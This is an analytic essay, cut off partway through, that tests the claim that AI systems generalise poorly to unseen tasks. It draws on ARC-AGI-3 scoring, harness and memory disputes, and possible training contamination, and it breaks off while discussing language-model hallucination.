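# Poor generalisation to unseen tasks and agents, and whether open-ended training fixes it

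## The argument and the terms it uses

Unlike an ordinary program, which follows rules that somebody wrote, a machine-learning system learns from data or practice. Generalisation is how well it performs on cases that its training did not contain. Researchers usually check this by holding back part of the data and testing the trained system on that part. This reveals little about other kinds of cases, because the held-back data comes from the same source as the training data. Research on systems that act, such as game-playing programs, often skipped even this test. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out that on popular test suites, researchers scored a system on exactly the game it had practised.

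Some researchers blame poor generalisation on the training itself and propose making it open-ended, with a generator that keeps producing tasks that are new to the system and learnable by it. Samvelyan sets out their case in full in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, a doctoral thesis from University College London dated October 2024 and posted in December 2025. The thesis names GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 as the state-of-the-art large language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text), so its remarks about such models describe an older generation.

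### A maze-solving agent

A program that has to find its way out of mazes is an example of an agent. The maze is its environment, the world (real or simulated) in which it acts and receives observations. At each step, this agent observes the eight squares around its own and makes one of four moves. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose each move from what it has observed so far. A policy can be as simple as "turn left whenever possible", but a good one for this agent needs some memory, because the agent sees only eight squares at a time and could not otherwise tell a corridor it has already tried from a new one.

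A task is an environment together with a goal and any other agents in it. "Reach the exit" and "collect every coin" are two tasks in one maze. The goal enters training as reward, a number that the agent receives after each action, such as 1 for stepping onto the exit and 0 for anything else. Researchers usually discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor a little below 1 for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, leaving the maze on the 20th move is worth 0.99 to the power 19, about 0.83, and leaving on the 60th is worth about 0.55, so the shorter route scores higher. Reinforcement learning (RL) is training in which a system tries actions and a learning algorithm adjusts its policy towards those that earn reward, so the agent has to learn to avoid dead ends without being told what they are.

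The training distribution is the range of tasks a system is trained on and how often each one appears. If the designers prepare 200 mazes and pick one at random for each practice run, the training distribution is those 200 mazes, each appearing equally often. The number 200 comes from Procgen, a test suite in which a program builds the levels of simple video games from a numerical seed. Kirk and colleagues describe the standard protocol as training on 200 fixed levels and testing on the full range.

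For an agent trained on 200 mazes, a 201st from the same generator is new only in its layout. A maze twice the size, or one with an icy floor, differs in more than layout, and an agent that copes with new layouts may fail there. For this reason, Kirk and colleagues treat generalisation as a class of problems, and they warn that a method which helps in some settings could do harm in others. The claim that an agent copes with unseen tasks therefore means little without a description of how those tasks differ from the training tasks.

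Tests on new mazes are usually zero-shot, meaning the agent gets no further training or practice before it is scored. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes this from neighbouring fields, such as transfer learning, that allow an agent several attempts at the new task so that it can adjust. A zero-shot agent may still use what it finds out during its single attempt.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a narrower set of examples or tasks. For example, the designers might give the finished maze agent another month on twenty icy mazes. This can weaken the model on other tasks, although *Demystifying AI Agents* (2025) presents fine-tuning as specialisation without loss of general ability. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports that RL training of language-model agents in one domain raised their scores there and often lowered them elsewhere.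 In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), most agents improved a little in environments they had not trained in, but 7-billion-parameter models trained on BabyAI, a simple grid world, fell from 28.59 to 10.25 on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

These terms carry over to language models fairly easily. A model produces text piece by piece, and *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) likens this to an agent continuously taking actions in an environment. In RL, the program that always turns left is also an agent, but usage outside RL has become narrower. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reserves "AI agent" for a system that plans, works through multi-step tasks and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight.

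A second agent added to the maze is a co-player, whether it races the first agent to the exit or holds a door open for it. Samvelyan sees a special difficulty in co-players because their behaviour changes in response to what the first agent does, whereas the walls are fixed before the run begins.

### The generalisation gap and the human shortfall

The phrase "does badly on new tasks" covers two complaints. One compares the system with itself. Its generalisation gap is its score on tasks like its training minus its score on unseen tasks. Kirk and colleagues write this, for a policy π, as

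GenGap(π) = R(π, training tasks) − R(π, test tasks)

where R is the average total reward that the policy earns over a set of tasks. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) applies the same idea to language models trained by RL and notes that, when training and test tasks differ substantially, the gap can be as large as the whole range of possible reward.

The other complaint is that the system does worse than skilled people on unseen tasks. The human shortfall is skilled people's score on those tasks minus the system's. If an agent solves 92% of familiar mazes and 61% of new ones, and skilled people solve 85% of the new ones, the gap between familiar and new mazes is 31 points and the human shortfall is 24. The table adds three more agents, and all the figures are invented.

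| Agent | Familiar mazes | New mazes | Skilled people, new mazes | Generalisation gap | Human shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong on its own mazes | 92% | 61% | 85% | 31 | 24 |
| Mediocre everywhere | 70% | 66% | 85% | 4 | 19 |
| Moves at random | 5% | 5% | 85% | 0 | 80 |
| Very strong | 99% | 88% | 85% | 11 | −3 |

The random walker has the smallest gap of the four, so a small gap doesn't show that an agent performs well. Kirk and colleagues point out this flaw and advise researchers to look at the test score first and use the gap as a supplement. The shortfall equals the gap minus the agent's lead, which is its score on familiar tasks minus people's score on new ones (31 − 7 = 24 in the top row). An agent whose lead is larger than its gap therefore still beats people on new tasks, as the very strong agent does despite losing 11 points on new mazes.

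Something similar happens with Atari games, a standard test bed for RL. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, altered the games after training and tested the agents again. IMPALA, a widely used RL method, lost more than half its score on 10 of 15 altered games, but its average over a wider set of alterations stayed above the expert-human score. This comparison makes IMPALA look better than it should, because the expert scores come from the original games, and the ordinary players in the same study mostly scored higher on the altered ones. Measuring the shortfall properly requires testing people and the system on the same task.

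*AI GameStore* (2026) makes such a comparison. Seven vision-language models (language models that also take images) played short episodes of 100 generated games, and the best of them scored under 10% of the human average on most of the games. The result describes models as of February 2026. It shows a shortfall, but measuring a gap as well would require the models' scores on games like those in their training.

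Either measure can mislead. New tasks may be harder than the old ones, which produces a gap even in a system that generalises well. To avoid this, Blüml and colleagues chose alterations that make a game easier, or at least no harder, such as stopping all the traffic in a game about crossing a road. They checked that the altered games were no harder by testing about 130 people, who practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes. People's scores rose on 13 of the 15 games, while the agents' scores fell on most of them, so difficulty is a poor explanation for the agents' lower scores. The shortfall can mislead because it depends on who counts as skilled and how long they practised.

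Samvelyan often uses a third measure, regret, which is the best score attainable on a task minus the agent's score. If every new maze can be solved, the agent that solves 61% of them has a regret of 39 points, regardless of how well people do.

### Samvelyan's five claims

The thesis makes its case in continuous prose. Taken apart, it comes to five claims.

1. AI systems do worse than skilled people on tasks unlike those in their training.
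2. Errors of fact, unsafe answers and biased outputs come from the same weakness.
3. The cause is a fixed, finite set of training challenges.
4. Generating new challenges without end yields agents that cope with unseen tasks.
5. The same training yields agents that cope with co-players they have never met.

Claim 1 compares models with people more sharply than Samvelyan does. He writes that models often excel only at tasks similar to their training data, which describes the gap, and he mentions people mainly as the champions whom game-playing systems have beaten. The comparison is worth adding because without it the claim amounts to little more than that practice helps, which is also true of people.

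The opening chapter supports Claim 2 with a single sentence, which attributes such errors to "a lack of robustness in handling varied user inputs". Samvelyan gives more of the reasoning later, arguing that every prompt has a safe and appropriate reply, even if only a refusal. The gap between that reply and the model's actual reply can then be used as regret is used in a maze, and a prompt built to provoke a bad answer corresponds to a hard level. The analogy fits safety best, and it is less clear how it applies to plain factual errors.

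Claim 3, the "learning wall", is that a system stops improving once it has mastered a fixed set of challenges, because it has nothing more to learn from them. In his closing chapter, Samvelyan extends the claim to language models, arguing that the supply of human text is finite and may run out, and that labelled examples from human annotators are scarce, slow to collect and expensive. The term covers both the idea that learning stops and the idea that the finished system fails on new tasks, but the second does not follow from the first. For example, a maze agent might stop improving after 200 mazes because it has found a search method that works in any maze.

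He illustrates the wall with three older lines of research: ImageNet classifiers, which learn to categorise photographs from a fixed collection; Atari agents, which train on one unchanging game and stop learning when their scores level off; and teams of agents that learn to fight set battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. Other researchers have examined all three closely, and some of the examples support his argument better than others.

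The best example comes from StarCraft. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook, Samvelyan and colleagues (2022) studied the standard set of battles, in which each side always starts with the same units in the same positions. They trained agents that could observe only their own identity and the time step, and so could only replay a memorised sequence of moves. These blind agents learned a good policy in 10 of the 14 battles, because the fixed setup let them win without seeing the enemy. When the researchers randomised the units and starting positions, the blind approach stopped working, and leading algorithms struggled with many of the new battles.

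Atari is a close second. In Pong, the computer's paddle follows the ball up and down, and agents learn to infer the ball's height from that paddle. Blüml and colleagues built a version in which the paddle stays still while the ball travels towards the agent. This makes the game no harder for a person, but it removes the agent's cue. The result is good evidence that agents learn shortcuts, but weaker evidence that a longer supply of challenges would fix this. Blüml and colleagues place more hope in building human-like assumptions into the agent, such as dividing the scene into objects.

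ImageNet is an awkward case for the argument. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected a new test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, with the best model dropping from 83% to 72%. Each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, so the newest models did not lose the most accuracy. This is evidence against the suspicion that years of tuning against the old test images had inflated the earlier scores. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to slightly harder images. The classifiers were brittle, as Samvelyan would expect, but a decade of work on one static collection had kept improving accuracy on photographs that no model had seen.

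### What the conclusion rests on

Claim 1 is empirical, and researchers can settle it for a given system and kind of novelty by collecting scores. Claim 2 is partly empirical, because researchers can count false or unsafe answers, but the idea that these answers share a source with failures on new tasks is an explanation. Claims 3, 4 and 5 are causal. Claim 3 is about what produces the failure, and claims 4 and 5 are predictions about what happens when someone changes the training.

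The recommendation to make training open-ended depends on claims 3 and 4. Claim 1 could be true for reasons unrelated to the supply of tasks. For example, the maze agent may have too little memory, or its reward may favour a bad habit. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) reports a result with a similarly unclear cause. A fine-tuned language model with 1.7 billion parameters did well on the planning problems it had trained on and produced no valid plans in two new domains. Its plans there were correct in form and seldom broke the domain's rules, but they looped or wandered. The cause might be too few training domains or too small a model, and the score alone can't show which. The paper calls the result strong evidence of a severe gap in its own setting and does not extend it to fine-tuning in general.

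If claim 3 is true and claim 4 is false, the fixed set causes the poor generalisation, but the proposed replacement does not fix it. This might happen if the generator produces only mazes and the agent is then needed to find its way round a warehouse. Kirk and colleagues observe that it is easy to construct collections of tasks in which the training tasks do not help with the test tasks, unless one has strong prior knowledge about the test tasks. In such cases, an endless supply of training tasks would not help either.

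The reverse case, where claim 4 holds and claim 3 fails, is more favourable to Samvelyan. Open-ended training then works, but using 20,000 fixed mazes instead of 200 might work too, and the choice would depend on which takes fewer resources. He needs both claims to support the conclusion in his last chapter that the standard approach of designing challenges by hand and training on them is insufficient. He is more guarded in his first chapter, where he calls open-endedness "a promising path forward".

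Claim 5 needs its own evidence. Mathematically, a co-player can be treated as part of the environment, which would make claim 5 part of claim 4. Kirk and colleagues mention this option but leave co-players out of their survey because researchers tend to use quite different methods for them. Training an agent on a million different mazes against copies of itself varies the layout but exposes the agent to only one kind of opponent.

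## Unseen tasks, and how current systems compare with people on them

Samvelyan's first claim is that AI systems do worse than skilled people on tasks unlike those in their training. Testing it requires deciding what counts as unlike. A maze, for example, can differ from the training mazes in its layout, but also in other ways.

### Five ways for a task to be new

| What is new | Maze example | What still applies from training |
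|---|---|---|
| Instance | A 201st maze from the same generator | Everything except the layout |
| Combination | Ice and locked doors together, after mazes with one or the other | Knowledge of each part, though not of how they interact |
| Rules | Walls that shift after every tenth move | The goal and the controls |
| Goal | Collecting coins, after training to reach the exit | Knowledge of how mazes work |
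| Interface | The same maze with the four moves on different buttons | Everything, once the agent has worked out the buttons |

Kirk and colleagues sort test suites in a similar way, by whether the starting state, the observations, the dynamics (how the world responds to an action) or the reward varies from task to task. They also distinguish tests that stay within the range of values the agent encountered in training, tests that combine values it encountered only separately, and tests that go outside that range.

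New goals pose a special problem because an agent can be very good at mazes and still not know that its designers now want it to collect coins. In a fair zero-shot test of a new goal, the agent must either be told the goal or have some way to work it out.

Many published tests change several things at once. Agents that trained in BabyAI's grid world and then had to shop online faced new rules, a new goal and a new interface together, so their low scores don't show which change was responsible. Other tests change only one thing. Recht and colleagues tested on new photographs, which changed only the instances, and Blüml and colleagues changed one rule of Pong by making a paddle motionless.

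Most serious chess games soon reach a position that nobody has played before. The rules, the goal and the board are unchanged, so the position is only a new instance of the same task, and chess programs have long beaten champions from such positions. If a new instance counted as an unseen task, claim 1 would have been false for decades.

Suppose instead that someone renames the pieces, so that the bishop becomes the lamp and the knight becomes the gate. A conventional chess program stores each piece as a number, so the new names make no difference to it. For a language model, they are a new interface. It learned much of its chess from text in which the word "bishop" appears next to bishop moves, and it can't draw on that text until it has translated the names. Novelty therefore depends on the system's training as well as on the task.

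An agent can score lower on a longer version of a familiar task without generalising poorly, because more steps give it more chances to make a mistake. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 20 steps without error in 82% of attempts and 200 steps in 13%, even if it has practised every kind of step. The lower score is evidence of poor generalisation only if the error rate per step also rises, for example because the agent's memory fills up and it loses track of what it did earlier.

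Secret tests in a well-known genre matter most when interpreting test scores. For example, a test-maker might keep 100 puzzles secret, while a developer who has never seen them writes a program that generates a million puzzles of the same type and trains a model on those. Every test puzzle is still new to the model, but it belongs to a type the model has trained on.

The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that leading models absorbed the format of its first two ARC-AGI tests during training, by accident or design. In these tests, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces the third test, describes one way this could happen, in which a developer has a model generate such puzzles, check its own solutions and train on millions of correct ones. As evidence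 for its suspicion, the Foundation cites Google's Gemini 3, which used the tests' colour code (3 for green, 6 for magenta) in its reasoning although the prompt did not mention it. This is good evidence that ARC puzzles were in the training data, but weaker evidence of training on generated puzzles, because the public puzzles had been on the web for years.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

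François Chollet, who designed the ARC tests, proposed a way round this problem in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) by defining intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. If two programs each solve 80 of the 100 secret puzzles, one after practising on 50 puzzles and the other after a million, they are equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent by this definition.

Chollet's formula gives a system more credit for a task the more the test differs from what the system practised. It divides that credit by the sum of the system's built-in knowledge (priors) and its practice (experience), then averages the result over a range of tasks. Chollet reserves the term "developer-aware generalisation" for success in situations that neither the system nor its developers had met, which excludes the case of the developer with the million generated puzzles.

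The definition of an unseen task is hard to apply to a large language model, because the training text is vast and outsiders seldom know what it contains. People also bring a lifetime of experience to a test. The ARC tests deal with this by drawing only on knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as that hidden objects still exist, that things fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. They avoid words, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go".

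### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo its last move or select a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. The instructions amount to telling the model that it is playing a game and should win. It has to find out what the keys and objects do and what counts as winning.

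In terms of the table above, each game has new rules and a new goal, but much the same interface as the others. To test whether two games were really different, the designers also checked whether a single program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too alike.

The Foundation published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It keeps 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models. These tests require sending the games to the companies' servers, which carries a small risk of leakage. It reserves another 55 fully private games for its prize contest. The private games are harder than the public ones and have deliberately different mechanics, so that practice on the public games helps less.

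To set the human standard, the Foundation tested 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game solved. They had one attempt at each game, with a prompt to finish after 20 minutes and a cut-off at 30. They made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, and the Foundation considered a game for inclusion only if at least two people had completed every level.

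The Foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two people in a panel of about ten solved each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the plays and solves for each public game, which total 145 complete solutions in 342 plays, or 42%. All ten players solved the easiest game, but only 2 of 14 solved one of the hardest. An ordinary person therefore fails to finish more than half of these games at the first attempt, and the public games are easier than the others.

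Some readers objected to the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI. *momom2's Shortform*, a forum post, calls it "basically p-hacking", that is, choosing a measure that guarantees the desired result. The accusation goes too far, since the Foundation published its scoring rules and its data on the public games. But the post is right that the contrast compares the combined results of a panel of people with the results of a single AI system.

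### Scoring one level

The score depends on how many actions the agent takes compared with people. For each level, the Foundation ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and takes roughly the middle one as the baseline. (It originally used the second-best person, but one lucky run could then set the standard.) If the baseline is *h* actions and the agent takes *a*, then

level score = (*h* / *a*)²

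If the baseline for a level is 20 actions, an agent that takes 25 actions scores (20/25)², or 64%. An agent that takes 40 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 4%. The Foundation stops a run at five times the human median, so slower solutions score nothing. An agent that beats the baseline earns a small bonus, which the Foundation caps so that one exploit can't distort the average. The paper's text gives the maximum level score as 115%, but its printed formula squares 1.15, which gives 132%.

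Later levels count for more. In a five-level game the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If the agent scores 100%, 64% and 25% on the first three levels and never finishes the fourth, its score for the game is

(1 × 1.00 + 2 × 0.64 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 = 20.2%

although it completed three levels out of five. The final result is the average over all the games, and no game can contribute more than 100%.

The squaring and the weights make the score very different from a percentage of games solved. An agent would score about 0.4% if it finished only the first level of every five-level game and took four times as many actions as the baseline. It would score about 63% if it completed every level of every game with 26% more actions than the baseline, or if it matched people on five of every eight games and completed no levels in the rest.

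The formula counts only actions that affect the game, not reasoning between moves or what the model learned before the test. ARC-AGI-3 therefore measures part of what Chollet defined, namely how little experience of a new game the agent needs, given its earlier training.

### The scores in 2026

The table gives the best scores ARC Prize has published on its semi-private games. It also includes GPT-5.6 Sol because of its part in a later dispute. A harness is the software around a language model that supplies its memory, tools and instructions.

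| Month | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | ARC Prize's own | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC Prize's own | 7.78% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | ARC Prize's own | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's own ("Standard") | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | Not listed | 97.46% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Not listed | 97.72% |
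| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | Not listed | 99.09% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | Not listed | 100.00% |

The figures for October and November come from ARC Prize's *Results*, a running table that lists the Provider Adapter score for GPT-6. The later high scores may come from similar setups, so comparing them with the 62.7% would be a mistake.

In March, leading language models did worse on these games than informed trial and error had done on earlier ones. The Foundation had held a trial contest with three hidden games in the summer of 2025, and the winner, a small neural network that learned during play which actions changed the picture, scored 12.58%. The games were different and the Foundation has since adjusted its scoring, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Scores did not improve in the spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18%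 for Claude Opus 4.7.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, was the first model to pass the human standard. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that it used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. If the 96% refers to all levels, it must come from the Provider Adapter runs, because a run that beat the baseline so often would score far above 62.7%. ARC Prize also observed that Astra worked out each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the state of play.

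Even Astra's 62.7% with ARC Prize's own harness may be better than it looks. OpenAI analysed the human records on the public games and estimated that the average tester scored 48%. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, but momom2, who has no such stake, guessed 40 to 80% from the published graphs. The average is far below 100% because it includes people who got stuck, whereas the baseline for each level excludes them. An average person would probably score lower on the semi-private games, which are harder than the public ones. If OpenAI's estimate is right, Astra outscored the average tester, though it fell 37 points short of the baseline.

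Many other models remain far below that level. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, released in November, scored 96.5% on the first ARC-AGI test and 81.7% on the second, but 2.55% on the third, which uses games with unfamiliar rules. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5%, 78.1% and 5.81%. The first two tests use grid puzzles, for which developers have had years of examples. Harness settings might account for some of the difference, but we would expect this pattern if models had learned to solve grid puzzles without gaining much general ability to learn new kinds of task.

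These scores are separate from ARC Prize 2026, the Foundation's $2 million contest on Kaggle. The contest uses the fully private games, and entrants must publish their code to receive prize money.

### The dispute over memory

The Foundation chose a plain harness, arguing that a general intelligence shouldn't need hand-made help with each new task. Its own trials also gave it some reason to be cautious about custom harnesses. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested them on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another it scored 0.0% with and without the harness. A harness can therefore overfit, as a model can, because its designers build in their knowledge of the games they have seen.

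In July, OpenAI made a different complaint in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on these games, although OpenAI said the model had solved an old open problem in mathematics. OpenAI blamed the score on how ARC Prize's harness handled memory.

Models of this type write out private reasoning before each reply. The harness discarded that reasoning after every action and kept only a record of the moves with brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again at each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model lost its early observations in long games.

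OpenAI changed two settings. The model kept its private reasoning from turn to turn, and when a conversation grew too long, it summarised the conversation and continued from the summary (compaction) instead of dropping old messages. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI ran this test itself, on games that anyone can study, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Some headlines also wrongly compared the 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.16%, which came from the harder semi-private games.

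Chollet accepted much of the complaint. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but had no objection to general settings that every customer can use, provided that testers report them along with the cost. When Astra came out, ARC Prize tested it both with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves, and with the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations.

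| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

More reasoning helps a lot with the Standard harness but makes almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and reasoning switched off. This fits OpenAI's diagnosis. If the harness throws away the model's conclusions, the model has to use its reasoning to reach them again, and more reasoning helps it do this better. The model has much less left to work out when its conclusions persist.

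According to TNW, the dispute shows that an assembled system earned the 99.9%, whereas OpenAI sells a model. This point has some merit, but it is hard to say what a model would score without any harness. A policy depends on what the agent has observed, and the harness determines which observations reach the model, so the same model has different policies under different harnesses. The maze agent of the previous section would also do badly if someone wiped its memory at every junction, but that would not show that it had failed to learn about mazes.

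The Standard score is useful for ranking models from different companies because every model gets the same treatment. On that score, OpenAI's models rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months. The Provider Adapter score is fairer for comparing a model with people, because the people in San Francisco could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier and did not have to rely on notes.

Most of the difference between Astra's score and GPT-5.6 Sol's must come from the model rather than the settings. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games, and Astra scored 99.9% on harder ones.

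Scores with specialised harnesses are weaker evidence. ARC Prize doesn't check them, and its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* accepts self-reported ARC-AGI-3 results on the public games. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that one such harness, Schema, scored about as well as the research behind Strands Agents' own system. The article also reports the company's own result and promotes its software for building agents. ARC Prize has shown that a perfect public score can mean little by releasing a program that scores 100% on the public games simply by replaying human moves.

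Controlled comparisons are more informative. In *Continual Harness*, Karten ran the same model in two harnesses, neither with access to the rules, and reports scores of 20.54% and 8.25%. This result is also self-reported and on the public games, but it agrees with OpenAI's finding that how a system handles past experience can double or triple its score.

### Whether the games were really new to Astra

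The memory dispute leaves open a more serious doubt, which is whether OpenAI trained Astra on thousands of generated games in the style of ARC-AGI-3. If it did, the semi-private games would be less new to Astra than their designers intended. In its paper, the Foundation describes this practice as a form of overfitting and promises to discount it as far as possible on the official leaderboard. But ARC Prize tests models through the companies' servers and can't inspect the training data.

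When OpenAI's o3 made its breakthrough on the first ARC-AGI test in December 2024, Chollet stated in an announcement, which Willison (2024) reproduces, that OpenAI had trained it on the test's public training set. That set is meant for training, but the disclosure still mattered for how people read the score. OpenAI's July post on ARC-AGI-3 describes memory settings in detail but doesn't address whether GPT-5.6 Sol or any other model was trained on similar games.

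Such training would teach the model the interface and general habits such as trying each key once and watching what changes. It could also teach the typical goals of small grid games. It would help less with mechanics that appear in no public game, and the designers chose the private games because they differ from the public ones. A model with this background would still have to discover new rules in each game, and do so in fewer moves than most people. It would resemble a person who has played many puzzle games, as some of the people in San Francisco surely had.

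The best score rose from 0.5% to nearly 100% in about six months, and within weeks a second company had passed 97%. A general advance in learning could explain this rapid rise, but so could a race to train on the best-known unsolved test. One way to distinguish these explanations is to look at tests that developers had less reason to prepare for.

### Tests that leading systems have not mastered

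Results on games outside the ARC series are hard to interpret. The very low scores in *AI GameStore* date from February 2026, when the leading models were also failing at ARC-AGI-3, so they are little evidence of how the autumn's models would perform. Unlike ARC-AGI-3, the test required models to read the game from images. An agent that excels with a text grid and unlimited time between moves may still struggle with a game that it has to watch.

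OpenAI's July post cites a more favourable case from Ethan Mollick, who showed GPT-5.6 Sol winning a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training cutoff. This is a single demonstration with no human comparison. The game is also a sequel to a popular one, so much of what is new in it consists of new instances and combinations of familiar parts.

Current systems have more room to improve on tests of practical work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents the model as the best in the world at using a computer. However, in the company's own results, quoted by Live Science, Astra scored only 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of system administration and software engineering, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, in which an agent carries out business procedures across several applications. Without human scores on the same tasks, these figures can't show whether Astra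 does worse than people. It is also unclear whether the tasks differed from Astra's training, because companies train heavily on computer use.

Little of Astra's success at new games carried over to practical work. Its score on ARC-AGI-3 rose about eightfold on the like-for-like harness, but in September the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 61 on its general index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Live Science reports that Astra did worse than its predecessor on tests of customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. If practical work mainly required quick learning of the kind used in new games, the index should have risen too. Practical work evidently depends on other things, such as knowledge, care over long stretches and judgement about what a customer wants.

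Research is perhaps the hardest kind of unseen task, because its aim is to find something new. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two machine-learning papers that were still unpublished, so the answers could not have been in the training data. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may be overly critical of someone else's answer to their question. Both models also predate Astra. Still, unlike most practical tests, the study compares agents with skilled people who had done the same work.

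People also keep an advantage in cost, at least under Chollet's broad notion of efficiency. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game if spread over the 55 semi-private games. Human testers played about nine games in a session, so each game cost the Foundation around $15 plus any bonus. Prices for a given level of AI performance tend to fall, so this gap may not last long.

### How far claim 1 still holds

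Claim 1 is now false of the best systems on short, turn-based games with new rules and an unstated goal. These games were designed to expose the weakness that Samvelyan describes, and in March every model that the Foundation tested showed it. By September one model, Astra, was beating the median person on nearly every level when its memory was kept intact. Any training on similar games might make this result weaker evidence about entirely new genres, but Astra would still have beaten the median person on these games. The people in the comparison were members of the public who had never seen the games. ARC Prize has not reported how Astra compares with the best player on each level, so the comparison with "skilled people" in a stronger sense remains untested.

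The claim is still true of many other systems. Models such as Inkling 2 Small score in the single digits on the same games, and the Atari agents that Blüml and colleagues studied lost points when a game became easier. Both cases involve new rules. New instances of a familiar task never supported the claim well, since chess programs play well in positions they have not seen before.

It probably also holds for long, loosely specified work that an expert judges, but the evidence is thin and a few months old, and this field has changed a lot within a few months. Such tasks differ from the games in length, in how vague the goal is and in the knowledge they require, so systems may fail at them for reasons that have little to do with novelty.

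Samvelyan therefore has to argue from a narrower premise than he could reasonably have assumed in 2024. A shortfall on unfamiliar rules can still be a reason to change how people train smaller models and game-playing agents. It can't be a reason to change how they train the leading language models, but if developers closed the gap by generating an ever wider range of training tasks, those models' scores would support his remedy.

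## Whether factual, unsafe and biased outputs are failures of generalisation

Samvelyan's second claim is that factual errors, unsafe answers and biased outputs come from the same weakness as poor results on unseen tasks. If he is right, training that fixes one of these problems should help with the others. Otherwise, a model could play every unfamiliar game well and still make up someone's date of birth or repeat a stereotype.

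### A criterion

An error on a new input is a failure of generalisation if the system behaves correctly on the inputs it trained on. For example, a maze agent fails to generalise if it solves its 200 training mazes but gets lost in a new one. A wrong answer alone isn't enough to identify a failure of generalisation, because the system might get familiar cases wrong too.

Two other sources of error cause mistakes even on familiar inputs. One is wrong or biased training data. A model that repeats a myth found many times in its training data has learned that data accurately. The other is a reward for the wrong thing. If the designers reward the maze agent for every step instead of for reaching the exit, it will wander even in mazes it was trained on.

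Missing information is harder to separate from poor generalisation. Suppose a model has read one person's birthday but not another's, and gets the first right and the second wrong. This meets the criterion as it stands, but no learner could work out the second date from the first. The criterion must therefore also require that the new input is connected to the old ones by some pattern a better learner could have used, as is the case with mazes.

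Language models complicate the question because developers train them in stages. Developers first fit a model to a vast body of text (pretraining), then train it further to follow instructions and avoid harmful replies (post-training). An output can therefore be consistent with the pretraining text and still be a failure of post-training.

### Errors of fact

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer a statistical explanation of plausible falsehoods, or hallucinations. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

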